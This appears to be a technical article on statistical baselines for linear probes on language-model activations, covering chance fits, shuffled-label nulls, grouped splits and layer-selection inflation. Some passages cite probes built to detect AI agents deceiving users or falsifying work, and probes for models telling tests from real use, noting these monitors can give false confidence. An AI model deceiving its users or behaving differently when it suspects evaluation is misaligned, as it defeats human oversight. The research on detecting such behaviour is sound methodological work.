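# Chance correlations in high-dimensional activations and the baselines that probing needs

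## What does a linear probe measure, and what should its score be compared with?

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activations to test whether they carry some piece of information. Researchers train only the probe and leave the network unchanged. If a probe can tell true sentences from false ones from a language model's activations alone, researchers often conclude that the model represents truth in some form. But other things can produce the same score, and much of the work in probing is ruling them out.

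*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, traces it to studies of word vectors in 2015. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) supplied the name and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Random baselines were in use by 2018, when *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) fitted the same classifiers to both trained and untrained networks. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gave probes random labels to learn. By 2025 and 2026, the claims had become more consequential. Researchers now use probes to study whether a model represents the truth of a statement, whether an AI agent is deceiving its user, and whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026)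 reviews the dispute over how general representations of truth are.

### Building the dataset

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, each token has an activation, which is a vector of numbers with d dimensions. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. The activation at layer 12 is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the first twelve layers have added (see the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

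Llama-3-8B is an open model with d = 4,096. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe on layer 12 of this model that sorts unambiguous true and false statements with 94% accuracy. Suppose a team tries something more modest, using one of the sets of true and false statements published in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). The set has 354 sentences of the form "The Spanish word 'X' means 'Y'". The team runs each sentence through the model, saves one activation per sentence and labels it 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. This produces a table of 354 rows and 4,096 columns, plus a column of labels.

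The team had to choose a layer and a token to get that table. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found across several models that truth probes tend to do best in the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark used the token for the punctuation mark that ends the sentence, because swapping activations around that point changed whether the model called the statement true. When they used the last word instead, the activations sometimes grouped by that word, so sentences ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

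There is no standard choice of which tokens and layers to use for a probe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) re-tested eight published probes for truth, lies and deception. One uses the final token of each statement, another uses every token of the response except the last five, and a third uses the model's answer to a follow-up question about whether it has just lied. Other studies pool the activations by averaging them over all tokens. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) has a variant that joins all layers end to end, which gives 131,072 columns on a 32-layer model with d = 4,096. A team that tries many of these options and reports the best has had many chances at a good score.

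### Fitting and scoring the probe

For a yes-or-no label the usual probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers in the activation h by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

p(true) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Fitting means finding the weights w and the constant b that minimise

−(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + α‖w‖²

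The first term is large when the probe gives low probability to the correct labels yᵢ of the N training examples. The second term, the regularisation, penalises large weights, and α sets how heavily. Researchers usually pick α by trying several values on a separate development set. The penalty matters here because the probe has 4,097 parameters and only 354 labels to fit them to. Without it, a probe that separates its training examples perfectly can keep lowering its loss by making its weights larger.

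When the label is a quantity, such as a city's latitude, ridge regression serves the same purpose, with squared error in place of the log term. Marks and Tegmark also use a simpler probe, whose direction is the average activation for true statements minus the average activation for false ones.

Researchers score a probe in three common ways. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than random ordering and 1 is perfect. For numeric labels, R² is the share of the variation in the label that the probe accounts for. Always guessing the average gives an R² of 0, and a bad probe can score below 0 on new data.

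AUROC can overstate how well a probe would work as an alarm. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe that detects falsification by AI agents and measured an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the cases when its threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%.

All of these scores should come from examples the probe was not fitted on. The simplest way is to set some aside, often 20%. With 354 statements, that leaves 71 for the test, and a probe whose real accuracy is 75% could by chance score anywhere from about 65% to 85% on a test of that size. Cross-validation instead divides the examples into, say, ten parts, fits the probe on nine and scores it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Every statement then counts towards the score, which reduces the uncertainty to roughly five points either way.

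### Four ways to score 75%

Suppose the team's probe reaches a held-out accuracy of 75%. Four different things could lie behind that number, alone or mixed together.

| Source of the score | In the example | Comparison that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance fit | Some direction among 4,096 dimensions happens to sort these statements | The same probe and the same search over layers, with shuffled labels |
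| Information already in the input | Certain words turn up mostly in true statements | A classifier that sees only the text, on the same splits |
| A confound in how the dataset was built | True statements are also the more predictable text | Test data in which the confound is absent or reversed |
| Something the model computed | The model put the two words together with what it knows of Spanish | The margin over the other comparisons, and over the same probe on an untrained network |

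Shuffled labels are an example of a null, a version of the experiment in which the effect of interest is absent by construction. The null's score shows how well the method can do without that effect. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) ran this check on probes that predict whether a model will answer a medical question correctly. With real labels, the AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.77. With shuffled labels, it averaged 0.488 over all layers, close to the chance value of 0.5. At the best layer, however, the shuffled score averaged about 0.56 over the sixteen combinations of model and writing style, and it reached 0.622 in one of them. A report of a probe's best-layer score should therefore compare it with the best-layer score from shuffled labels. The medical probes still score higher in that comparison, but by much less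 than the all-layer average suggests.

To address the second source, we can train the same kind of classifier on the words instead of the activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) does this for probes that detect unsafe prompts. It represents each prompt by its word counts, giving rarer words more weight (TF–IDF), and fits a logistic regression to these counts on the same eight folds as the probe.

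Confounds are harder to catch because they need not show up in word counts. In the Spanish dataset, the truth of a statement correlates at r = 0.95 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to its text. A probe that detected only predictable text would therefore score very well. To address this, Marks and Tegmark inserted "not" into each sentence, which reverses the correlation to −0.89, so a probe for predictability should then fail badly. They also made a set of nonfactual texts that end in either a likely or an unlikely token, to test how a probe for likelihood alone would perform.

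Probes for test awareness have a similar weakness. Researchers commonly train them to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat, and benchmark questions have a recognisable layout. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) concludes from experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that probe accuracy may reflect that layout, and warns that monitoring based on such probes can create false confidence. Activations may still carry a real signal of context. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites work by Devbunova that recovered one using a paired design that varied format and context separately.

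The last row of the table needs some care because, in one sense, all the information a probe could find is already in the input. A model computes its activations from the text, and Alain and Bengio cite a theorem of information theory that such processing cannot add information about the label. But a layer can make the information easier to extract. Someone with a Spanish dictionary could label all 354 statements from the text alone, though a weighted sum of word counts could not. If a weighted sum of activations can, the model has done some of the processing needed to label them. In this sense, a probe can show that a model "computed" something. The score does not show whether the model uses the result, as Barez and colleagues stress.

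### Why 50% is rarely the right comparison

For a probe with two labels, 50% is often too low a baseline even for blind guessing, because one label may be more common than the other. If 70% of the statements are true, a classifier that always answers "true" scores 70%. This particular problem is easy to fix by balancing the data or reporting the share of the most common label.

The larger trouble is that blind guessing is seldom the real alternative. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe score "has no fixed meaning" until one knows what the input gives away, and calls that level the floor. To estimate it for the datasets of Marks and Tegmark, Garg fitted classifiers to short runs of characters and words from each statement. All of the datasets have a guessing rate of about 50%. The floors look quite different:

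- For statements that place a city in a country, the floor was 46%, no better than guessing.
- For the Spanish translations it was 65%, with a 95% interval from 52% to 76%.
- For statements of the form "x is larger than y" it was 99%. A sentence that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true, and no arithmetic is needed to learn that.

A score of 75% would therefore be respectable on the cities, but on the number comparisons it would be far worse than predicting from the first few words. On the Spanish statements, where the imagined team got this score, it falls inside the interval for the text alone. Garg also proposes putting scores on a common scale by subtracting the floor from the probe's score and dividing by the difference between the best possible score and the floor. With a floor of 65% and a ceiling of 100%, the team's probe gets 0.10 / 0.35, or 29%. With a floor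 of 50%, the accuracy of a coin toss, it would get 50%.

A baseline can also be below 50%. Garg fitted a text classifier on "larger than" statements and tested it on "smaller than" statements, where every cue in the wording predicts the wrong answer. It scored 0%. The published probes scored 7% on a 13-billion-parameter model and 55% on a 70-billion-parameter one. Although 55% is barely above chance, comparing the scores with 0% suggests that the larger model's probe had picked up more than the wording, and that the smaller model's probe had picked up little else.

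Some studies compare probes with random directions instead of a coin toss. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested whether its probes could separate prompts in a benchmark called MASK from prompts in WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.7 or more on six models, while random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer. This is a weak test because random directions average 0.5 on any data. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2, and a random draw is equally likely to give either one. The narrow spread around 0.5 does show that an arbitrary direction will not separate the two sets. But the comparison does not test for chance fit, because the random directions were not fitted to anything. It also does not rule out that the probe found the difference in format between a benchmark and a chat, since the results would look much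 the same in that case.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that guessing is also a flawed baseline because it does not separate structure that the model computed from structure that was already in the input. (The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish.) The paper lists several nulls that researchers can easily build, including shuffled labels and networks with random weights, and recommends that they state which one they used, since each tests something different.

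*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It used a probe to predict when language models are sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe comfortably beat a TF–IDF classifier, by 0.11 in AUROC. The study then built a stronger baseline by fitting a model to several signals that need no access to activations. This baseline reached an AUROC of 0.705, and adding the activations raised it to 0.772. The interval for the gain runs from −0.001 to 0.137, which just includes zero.

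## When can a linear probe fit any labels at all?

The imagined team has 354 Spanish statements, each with an activation of 4,096 numbers. A linear probe can sort these statements without error under any labelling, whether the labels mark true and false statements, odd and even rows, or heads and tails from a coin. To give statement i a score of yᵢ, which is +1 or −1, the probe must satisfy w · hᵢ + b = yᵢ. That makes 354 equations in 4,097 unknowns. Unless some activations are copies or combinations of others, the equations have solutions for each of the 2^354 possible labellings, and the solutions for any one labelling fill a space of 3,743 dimensions.

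Once the number of examples N passes 4,097, the equations usually contradict one another. A classifier can still fit the labels in some of these cases, because it only needs each score to be on the right side of zero. In *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, Cover (1965) calculated how many of the possible labelings of N points a linear classifier can fit.

### Counting the labellings

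Start with a probe that has no constant b, so that its hyperplane must pass through the origin. Of the 2^N possible labellings of N points in d dimensions, it can separate

C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

The points must be in general position, which means that every set of d or fewer of them is linearly independent. Random points from any distribution with a density are in general position with probability 1. Nothing else about their arrangement affects the count, which is the same for tightly clustered points as for widely scattered ones.

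The proof is short if we look at the weights instead of the points. Every probe is a vector w in a d-dimensional space of weights. For a given example h, the probes with w · h = 0 form a flat slice through the origin of that space. Probes on one side of the slice classify h as positive, and those on the other side classify it as negative. N examples make N slices, which cut the space into regions. Probes in the same region give the N examples the same labels, and probes from different regions label at least one example differently. The number of separable labellings is therefore the number of regions.

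Now add one more example. Its slice passes through some of the existing regions and cuts each of them in two. To count those regions, look at the new slice alone, which is itself a space of d−1 dimensions. The old slices cross it and divide it into C(N, d−1) pieces, one for each region that it cuts. Hence

C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1)

Starting from C(1, d) = 2, this rule produces the sum above, much as Pascal's triangle produces the binomial coefficients. Cover and Efron trace the geometry to Steiner, who proved the theorem for two and three dimensions in 1826, and to Schläfli, who extended it to d dimensions.

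The count is easy to check in the plane. Four lines through the origin make eight regions, so a probe without a constant can produce 8 of the 16 labellings of four points. Adding the constant b is the same as appending a 1 to every activation, which turns d into d+1 and raises the count to 14. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labellings the probe still cannot produce are those that give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels.

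Dividing the count by 2^N gives the probability that a probe can separate random labels. For a probe with a constant term, this is the probability of getting at most d heads in N−1 tosses of a fair coin.

### Two examples per dimension

With d = 4,096, every labelling is separable up to N = 4,097, because N − 1 tosses cannot give more than 4,096 heads. At N = 8,194, the chance of at most 4,096 heads in 8,193 tosses is one half, so half of the labellings are separable. The share stays close to one for most of the range between these two values. The notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* give a Gaussian approximation for the share. When the probe includes a constant term, the share is close to Φ((2(d+1) − N) / √N), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

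| Examples (N) | Share of random labellings a probe with d = 4,096 can separate |
|---|---|
| 354 | 100% |
| 4,097 | 100% |
| 8,000 | about 98% |
| 8,100 | about 85% |
| 8,194 | 50% |
| 8,300 | about 12% |
| 8,400 | about 1% |
| 8,600 | about 6 in a million |

Mehlig (2019), in the lecture notes *Artificial Neural Networks*, also considers adding randomly labelled points one at a time until no hyperplane can separate them by label. The number of points the probe can fit averages twice its number of weights. By the formula in those notes, this number has the same distribution for a probe with 4,097 weights as the number of coin tosses needed to get 4,097 heads, so it averages 8,194 with a standard deviation of about 91. Physicists study this threshold as the Gardner capacity (Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues, 2024, *Injectivity of ReLU networks*).

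The threshold rises in proportion to the number of inputs to the probe. A probe on all 32 layers joined end to end has 131,072 inputs and can separate half of all random labellings of 262,146 examples. Cover also showed that a family of curved separating surfaces has a capacity of about twice as many points as it has degrees of freedom. A quadratic probe, whose inputs also include all squares and pairwise products of the activation values, would have about 8.4 million weights at d = 4,096. It could fit random labels on almost any dataset a probing study is likely to collect.

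### Unbalanced labels and labels with signal

Cover's count treats all labellings alike, and when N is large nearly all of them are close to half positive. Probing datasets are often less even. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, worked out the threshold for other mixtures, assuming Gaussian activations and letting N and d grow together. They express it as a ratio d/N. Above the critical ratio, the data are almost certainly separable, and below it they almost certainly are not. For labels that are independent of the activations, the critical ratio is

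h = min over t of E[(tY − Z)₊²]

Here Y is a random label of +1 or −1, Z is a standard normal variable, and the subscript + means that negative values count as 0. With balanced labels, the best t is 0, which gives h = 1/2 and matches Cover's result of two examples per dimension. When 90% of the labels are positive, h falls to 0.255. In simulations with 4,000 examples and 50 repetitions per setting, Candès and Sur found that such data were never separable when the ratio was below 0.24 and always separable when it was above 0.28.

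A ratio of 0.255 means that a probe with 4,096 dimensions can fit random labels on about 16,000 examples when 90% of them share a label. The constant b alone gets that 90% right, so the weights only have to correct the other 10%. The formula gives about 9,200 examples when 70% of the labels are positive, and about 79,000 when 99% of them are the same. The last case matters for probes for rare behaviour. If a dataset has 50,000 conversations and 500 are labelled bad, a 4,096-dimensional probe could fit the labels perfectly even if the 500 were chosen at random.

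The threshold also falls when the labels depend on the activations. Candès and Sur model this with a logistic rule whose strength they can vary. As the rule gets stronger, the critical ratio drops towards zero, because the classes are already partly separated along one direction and a hyperplane needs fewer dimensions to separate them completely. A perfect fit to 4,000 balanced examples is no evidence that the labels mean anything. With 10,000, random labels would almost never allow a perfect fit, so finding one would be strong evidence that the labels have some connection to the activations, though it could be a connection to the wording of the inputs.

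### What happens to the weights

Logistic regression without regularisation fails when a hyperplane separates the classes. If w and b put every training example on the correct side, doubling them keeps the examples there and makes every prediction more confident. An example with a score of 2 has a predicted probability of 0.88 for its correct label and adds 0.127 to the loss. At a score of 4 it adds 0.018, and at 8 only 0.0003. The loss keeps falling towards zero as the weights grow, so no finite weights minimise it and the maximum likelihood estimate does not exist. The estimate exists only if the two classes overlap, meaning that every hyperplane leaves at least one example strictly on the wrong side.

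Software will still return the weights from the step where the optimiser stopped. Their size depends on the iteration limit, and predicted probabilities near 0 or 1 are a poor guide to how sure anyone should be. The regularisation term α‖w‖² prevents this, which is why *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses ridge-penalised logistic regression as its probe.

A team can check whether its classes are linearly separable without fitting a probe. Candès and Sur use a linear program that finds weights between −1 and 1 that put no example on the wrong side and maximize the sum of the scores, each multiplied by its label of 1 or −1. If the only solution is all zeros, the classes overlap. Running the program on shuffled labels shows whether a linear probe can fit arbitrary labels on the same activations.

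### Numeric labels, and labels past the threshold

For a numeric label, such as a city's latitude, the equivalent problem is an inflated R² on the training data. Suppose the labels are pure noise and the probe is an ordinary least-squares regression with a constant. On average, its R² on the data it was fitted to is

E[R²] = d / (N − 1)

With d = 4,096 and N = 5,000, a probe's expected training R² is d/(N−1), or about 0.82, even when the labels have no relation to the activations. After subtracting their mean, the N labels form a vector in a space of N−1 dimensions. The probe can reproduce the part of this vector that lies in the d-dimensional space the activations span. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, that part contains, on average, a fraction d/(N−1) of the vector's squared length. For shuffled labels, this average is exact for any activations, provided that none of the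 4,096 columns is a linear combination of the others and the constant. R² also varies little around the average, with a standard deviation of about 0.008 for Gaussian noise at N = 5,000.

This score has no cliff. It is 1 at N = 4,097, 0.5 at 8,193 and still 0.1 at about 41,000.

Past the separability threshold, a probe can no longer fit random labels perfectly, but it still fits most of them. If we fit a least-squares probe to random labels of +1 and −1 and use the sign of its output, its expected training accuracy is about Φ(√(r/(1−r))), where r = (d+1)/N. This is about 80% at N = 10,000, 69% at 20,000, and 58% at 100,000. A training accuracy of 80% on 10,000 balanced examples is therefore about what the probe would get on random labels.

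### How far this applies to real activations

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and many directions are correlated, but this alone does not affect whether a hyperplane can separate them. If a hyperplane separates the points h, then another separates the points Mh for any invertible linear map M, because the weights can undo the map. Candès and Sur use this fact to reduce every non-singular covariance to the identity. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* that linear maps into a larger space also preserve separability, as long as they keep distinct points distinct. Standardising the columns, rotating them or expanding them linearly to 16,384 numbers therefore neither adds nor removes a separable labelling. A nonlinear step can add or remove separable labellings, even in a network with random weights.

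Cover's theorem does not need Gaussian data, but the thresholds for unbalanced and informative labels depend on assumptions about the shape of the data's distribution. *The Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Tang and Ye, 2020) extends these thresholds to a broad family of elliptical distributions, some with heavier tails than the Gaussian. Tang and Ye also warn that the formula can fail outside their conditions, for example on log-normal data. For real activations, the figures of 16,000 and 79,000 are best treated as rough estimates.

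Exact duplicates are a more serious departure because they break general position. No probe can give two identical activations different labels. For example, before the first layer of a model like Llama-3-8B, the full stop at the end of each Spanish statement has the same vector in all 354 rows, so a probe there must give every row the same label. Repeated words have a similar effect at that depth. If a dataset has 10,000 rows but only 1,000 distinct vectors, each repeated ten times, a probe will almost certainly fail to separate random labels assigned independently to each row. But it can fit any labelling that gives all copies of a vector the same label, because it then has only 1,000 points to separate.

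Low rank also reduces capacity. If all the activations lie in a flat subspace of 500 dimensions, the probe has 500 useful weights and a constant, and it reaches the halfway point at 1,002 examples instead of 8,194. Exact low rank is a special case. More often, some directions vary so little that a probe needs enormous weights to use them. An unregularised probe can use them anyway, but a penalty on large weights makes them expensive. For ridge regression the effect has a standard measure, the effective number of free weights:

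Σ sⱼ / (sⱼ + α)

where sⱼ is the variance of the activations along their j-th principal direction. A direction whose variance equals α counts as half a weight. Suppose that 100 directions have a variance of 100α and the other 3,996 have a variance of α/100. The total is then about 139, and the probe has far less room for arbitrary labels than its 4,096 inputs suggest. The activations are just as separable as before. The penalty stops the probe from taking advantage of it.

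Gao and colleagues tested whether labels were linearly separable in last-token activations from six datasets of human-written text. The labels covered sentiment, sarcasm, hate speech and several kinds of true and false statement. For each dataset at each of 28 layers, they fitted a linear classifier with a very weak penalty and checked whether it reached zero training error. It did in 152 of 168 cases (90.5%). The sarcasm data were separable at all 28 layers, and CounterFact, a set of true and false factual statements, was separable at 22.

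The solver gave convergence warnings in a fair number of runs, so Gao and colleagues treat the result as a diagnostic. Failure to converge would mostly make the test undercount separable cases, because the solver may stop before finding a separating hyperplane, whereas zero errors prove that one exists. A larger limitation is that the test used the real labels. Labels with signal are easier to separate, so the 90.5% does not measure how often a linear probe could fit random labels on the same activations. Repeating the test with shuffled labels would measure this.

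The same paper tests whether accuracy on new data depends on the ratio of examples to dimensions, as theory for Gaussian data predicts. For two models, three datasets and two layers, Gao and colleagues trained probes on six fractions of the data and compared the held-out accuracy with a predictor built from the theory. Across the 12 settings, the median correlation was 0.90 and the median rank correlation was 0.86. These results are encouraging but less decisive than they sound, because the number of dimensions stayed fixed within each comparison, so the ratio changed only with the number of examples. Separating the two would also require activations of very different widths. Each correlation rests on six training sizes, and the reported values are the best over a grid of penalties, which biases them upwards.

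### Fitting is not generalising

Probes that fit the training data perfectly can still classify a new example differently, and the slices from Cover's proof give a way to measure how often this happens. A region of weights produces each separable labelling. If the slice for a new example cuts through that region, some of the probes in it classify the example as positive and others as negative. For a probe with a constant, this happens for a share C(N, d) / C(N, d+1) of separable labellings. With d = 4,096, the share is 100% for any N up to 4,096 and still 98% at 8,194. It falls to about a third at 16,400 examples and to a tenth at 45,000. Below the threshold, then, the training labels almost never determine the label of a new example. If the probe gets new examples right, something else must be responsible, such as the choice of penalty or a strong pattern in the activations.

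Results from Gao and colleagues show that a probe's fit to its training data reveals little about its accuracy on new examples. Their hate-speech data and their statements about cities were each separable at 26 of 28 layers. But on held-out examples, the best-layer accuracy across six models was 74% to 79% for hate speech and about 99% or higher for cities.

The strength of the penalty also matters here. On the hate-speech data with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, held-out accuracy averaged over all layers was 67.6% with a fixed weak penalty and 75.0% with a penalty tuned on separate validation data. Tuning also made the probes more repeatable. Gao and colleagues refitted the probes 20 times, dropping a random fifth of the data each time, and compared the resulting directions. Across three models and six datasets, the median similarity between directions was 0.90 with tuning and 0.81 without, where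 1 means the directions coincide.

Their Gaussian model suggests why these go together. It splits the probe's direction into a part aligned with the true signal and a perpendicular part that comes from chance patterns in the training sample. With the signal strength fixed, accuracy on new data depends on the ratio of the two. If the labels are random, the aligned part is zero and the expected accuracy on new balanced data is 50%, however well the probe fits its training set. The team's probe can score 100% on its 283 training statements whether the labels record truth or are random, so any evidence about truth has to come from the 71 held-out statements.

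## Does testing on held-out data remove the problem?

If someone replaces the labels on the team's Spanish statements with coin tosses and trains a probe on them, this null probe's accuracy on the 71 held-out statements averages 50%, however badly it has overfitted. The probe's answers are fixed before the test, and each held-out label is a separate coin toss, so it matches the probe's answer half the time.

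Held-out data therefore removes the worst of the problem. But the argument covers only the average score over many repetitions and requires test labels independent of everything that shaped the probe, including the choice of layer. Most remaining errors come from overlooking one of these conditions.

The chance level also depends on the kind of score. For AUROC it is 0.5 whatever the mix of labels, and for accuracy it can be higher than 50% when one label is more common. For R² it is below 0. The least-squares probe in the last section, with 4,096 dimensions and 5,000 examples, had an expected training R² of 0.82 on pure noise. On new data its expected R² is about −4.5 if the activations are Gaussian, because the probe cannot predict the labels and its fit to the training noise adds large errors. A held-out R² just above 0 can therefore indicate real signal.

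### How far can a null probe stray from 50%?

With 100 test items, half of them true, the number of correct answers from a null probe behaves like the number of heads in 100 coin tosses. Its standard deviation is 5, so the probe's accuracy falls between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases. The range narrows with the square root of the number of items, to 45–55% with 400 items and 47–53% with 1,000.

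For the team's 71 statements, the range is 38% to 62%. Their probe scored 75%, which a null probe would reach less than once in 30,000 tries. If the team fixed the layer and token in advance and the test statements are independent of the training statements, this score rules out chance. The wording of the statements could still produce the same score.

AUROC is about as noisy as accuracy when the classes are even. With 50 positive and 50 negative test items, a null probe scores between 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of cases. With 10 positive and 90 negative items, the range widens to between 0.31 and 0.69. The uncertainty depends mostly on the size of the smaller class, so a large test set with only ten examples of a rare behaviour still gives a noisy AUROC for a probe of that behaviour.

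### When related examples fall on both sides of the split

Now suppose the team wants more data and has a language model reword each Spanish statement, so that each has four wordings and there are 1,416 rows in total. The labels are again set by coin toss, but the team tosses once per statement and gives all four wordings the same label.

If the team assigns rows to the training and test sets at random, about 99% of the test rows have at least one other wording of the same statement in the training set. Different wordings of a statement probably have similar activations, and the probe can fit all the training labels. It will then tend to give a test row the label it learned for another wording of the same statement, which is the correct label. The score could come close to 100%, even though the labels are meaningless and no test row appeared in the training set.

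To fix this, the team has to split statements instead of rows:

| | Random rows | Grouped by statement |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 1,133 rows | All 4 wordings of 283 statements (1,132 rows) |
| Test set | 283 rows | All 4 wordings of the other 71 statements (284 rows) |
| Test rows with another wording in training | About 99% | None |
| Average accuracy on coin-toss labels | Up to nearly 100% | 50% |

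The grouped split restores the correct average, but the 284 rows are still only 71 statements in four wordings each. If the probe gives all four wordings of a statement the same answer, the test is equivalent to 71 independent coin tosses, and a null probe's accuracy still ranges from 38% to 62%. A team that treated the 284 rows as independent would expect a range of 44% to 56% and would find significant results too often.

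*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* uses 500 exam questions, each paired with a right and a wrong answer and rewritten in four styles, for a total of 4,000 texts. The researchers kept all the texts from a question on the same side of the train-test split. They also drew the right and wrong versions of a question together when they resampled the data to compute confidence intervals.

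A group can be any set of examples that share something, such as a person, a city, a sentence template or a source document. In an extreme case, some probes use every token of a response as a separate example, so a thousand responses of 200 tokens each give 200,000 rows but only a thousand labels.

A statement can also belong to two kinds of group, such as a city and a template. For example, 50 cities in 20 templates each give 1,000 statements. To test on new cities and new templates at once, a team might hold out 10 cities and 4 templates. That leaves 640 statements for training and 40 for testing. The team must discard the other 320, because each pairs a held-out city with a training template or a training city with a held-out template. Many teams will not want to lose that much data. They can hold out cities and templates in separate tests, as long as they claim only what each split tests.

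### Why some probes do worse than guessing

Splitting a dataset can also push scores down. Marks (2024) encountered this in the LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, while testing whether language models represent arbitrary combinations of features. As a control, Marks scrambled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B and fitted the same probes to the scrambled network. The dataset had 1,500 statements about which country a city is in and 1,500 negated ones. Marks trained the probes on 80% of each and tested them on the rest. Some probes scored below 50% on the test data, and a commenter asked how that was possible, since a probe that finds nothing should do no worse than guessing.

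Marks's answer used statements about India. If most of the India statements in the training set happen to be true, the probe may learn to call statements about India true. The full dataset has equal numbers of true and false India statements, so a surplus of true ones in the training set leaves a surplus of false ones in the test set, where the rule does worse than chance.

This effect can be strong. Suppose there are ten statements about India, five true and five false, and two of them are in the test set. The probe learns nothing about the India statements except which label was more common among the eight in training.

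- In two cases out of nine, both test statements are true. The training set then has three true and five false, so the probe answers "false" and gets both wrong.
- In another two cases out of nine, both are false, and the probe again gets both wrong.
- In the other five cases, one is true and one is false. The training set is tied, and either answer gets one of the two right.

The average accuracy is 5/18, or 28%. If the team instead holds out one statement at a time, the held-out statement's label is always the less common one among the other nine, and the accuracy is 0%.

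One remedy a commenter suggested in the thread is to draw the training and test sets separately, with replacement, from the full dataset, for example 500 training and 100 test statements from each half. This makes the draws independent, but about 28% of the test statements would also be in the training set, so a probe that memorised its training labels could score around 64% on noise. The commenter thought this much leakage was acceptable, but it seems too much for a null.

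Marks also reran the probes on 10,000 inputs made of random generated text followed by random words, to check that a larger dataset does not give scores far below 50%. That dataset is larger, but its labels are also no longer balanced within small groups such as countries, so the rerun cannot show which change matters. A grouped split, which puts all the statements about a country in the same set, solves the problem directly. If all ten India statements are in the training set, their labels balance out, so they do not push the probe toward either label for India. If all ten are in the test set, a probe that gives them all the same label gets five right.

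Another commenter called experiments with accuracies far below 50% "sketchy", and such results are a good reason to check the split. When a probe scores above 50%, the same effect can go unnoticed and may hide a weak signal. A team that cannot regroup its data should at least measure the probe's accuracy on meaningless labels, using the same split, before comparing any result with 50%.

### Choosing the best layer

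So far, the team has tested only one probe. In Llama-3-8B, it could fit a probe at 33 places for a given token, counting the input to the first layer. Suppose the team fits a null probe at each place, scores all 33 on the same 100 test items and reports the best score. If the scores were independent, the best would average about 60%. Trying five token positions and three penalties at each place makes 495 combinations, and the best of those would average about 65% under the same assumption.

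The real inflation should be smaller because layers are not independent. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. The medical study allows a rough check, because the researchers probed every second layer of four models with 26 to 34 layers and used the test set to pick the best layer for each model and writing style. With shuffled labels, the AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers but about 0.56 at the best layer, and it reached 0.622 in the highest of the 16 combinations of model and style. With real labels, the AUROC was 0.71 to 0.77.

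The 0.622 for meaningless labels is the highest of 240 layer scores from four models and four styles. With 200 test items, the size of the study's main test sets, a null AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the highest of 240 independent scores would average about 0.61 by chance. There are also clear signs that the scores are correlated across layers. For one model and style, the best shuffled score was 0.497, so all 14 layers tested were below 0.5. If the layers were independent, this would happen about once in 16,000 tries.

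The researchers also applied probes trained on one exam collection to new collections, keeping the layer that had worked best on the original. On a set of 100 reformatted questions, the AUROC averaged 0.559. When they instead picked the layer separately on the new questions, it rose to 0.589. On a larger set of 500 questions, it rose less, from 0.65 to 0.67. Some of these gains may be real, since a different layer may suit different questions, but the gain was larger on the smaller set, as we would expect from selection on noise.

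### Choosing the best feature

The 2009 scan that found apparent emotional responses in a dead salmon is a famous case of this problem. The researchers showed the fish photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes the result to a failure to correct for multiple comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about one test in twenty comes out positive when there is no real effect, so testing thousands of voxels will produce many false positives.

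The paper repeats the demonstration on a language model with random weights. It runs 300 film-review sentences through the model and averages the activations over each sentence. It then correlates the sentences' sentiment with each principal component (a direction along which the activations vary a lot) at each layer. Some of the correlations pass the 5% threshold, but according to the paper they probably would not survive correction for multiple comparisons. The paper calls this the easy case, because correction does not remove effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a random network. Those effects need a different comparison.

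Interpretability researchers now search over far more candidates than a model has layers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites activations as a sparse combination of many learned directions, called latents, and a single SAE can have over a hundred thousand of them. A researcher who wants to know which latent represents truth might correlate each one with the labels and report the one with the highest correlation.

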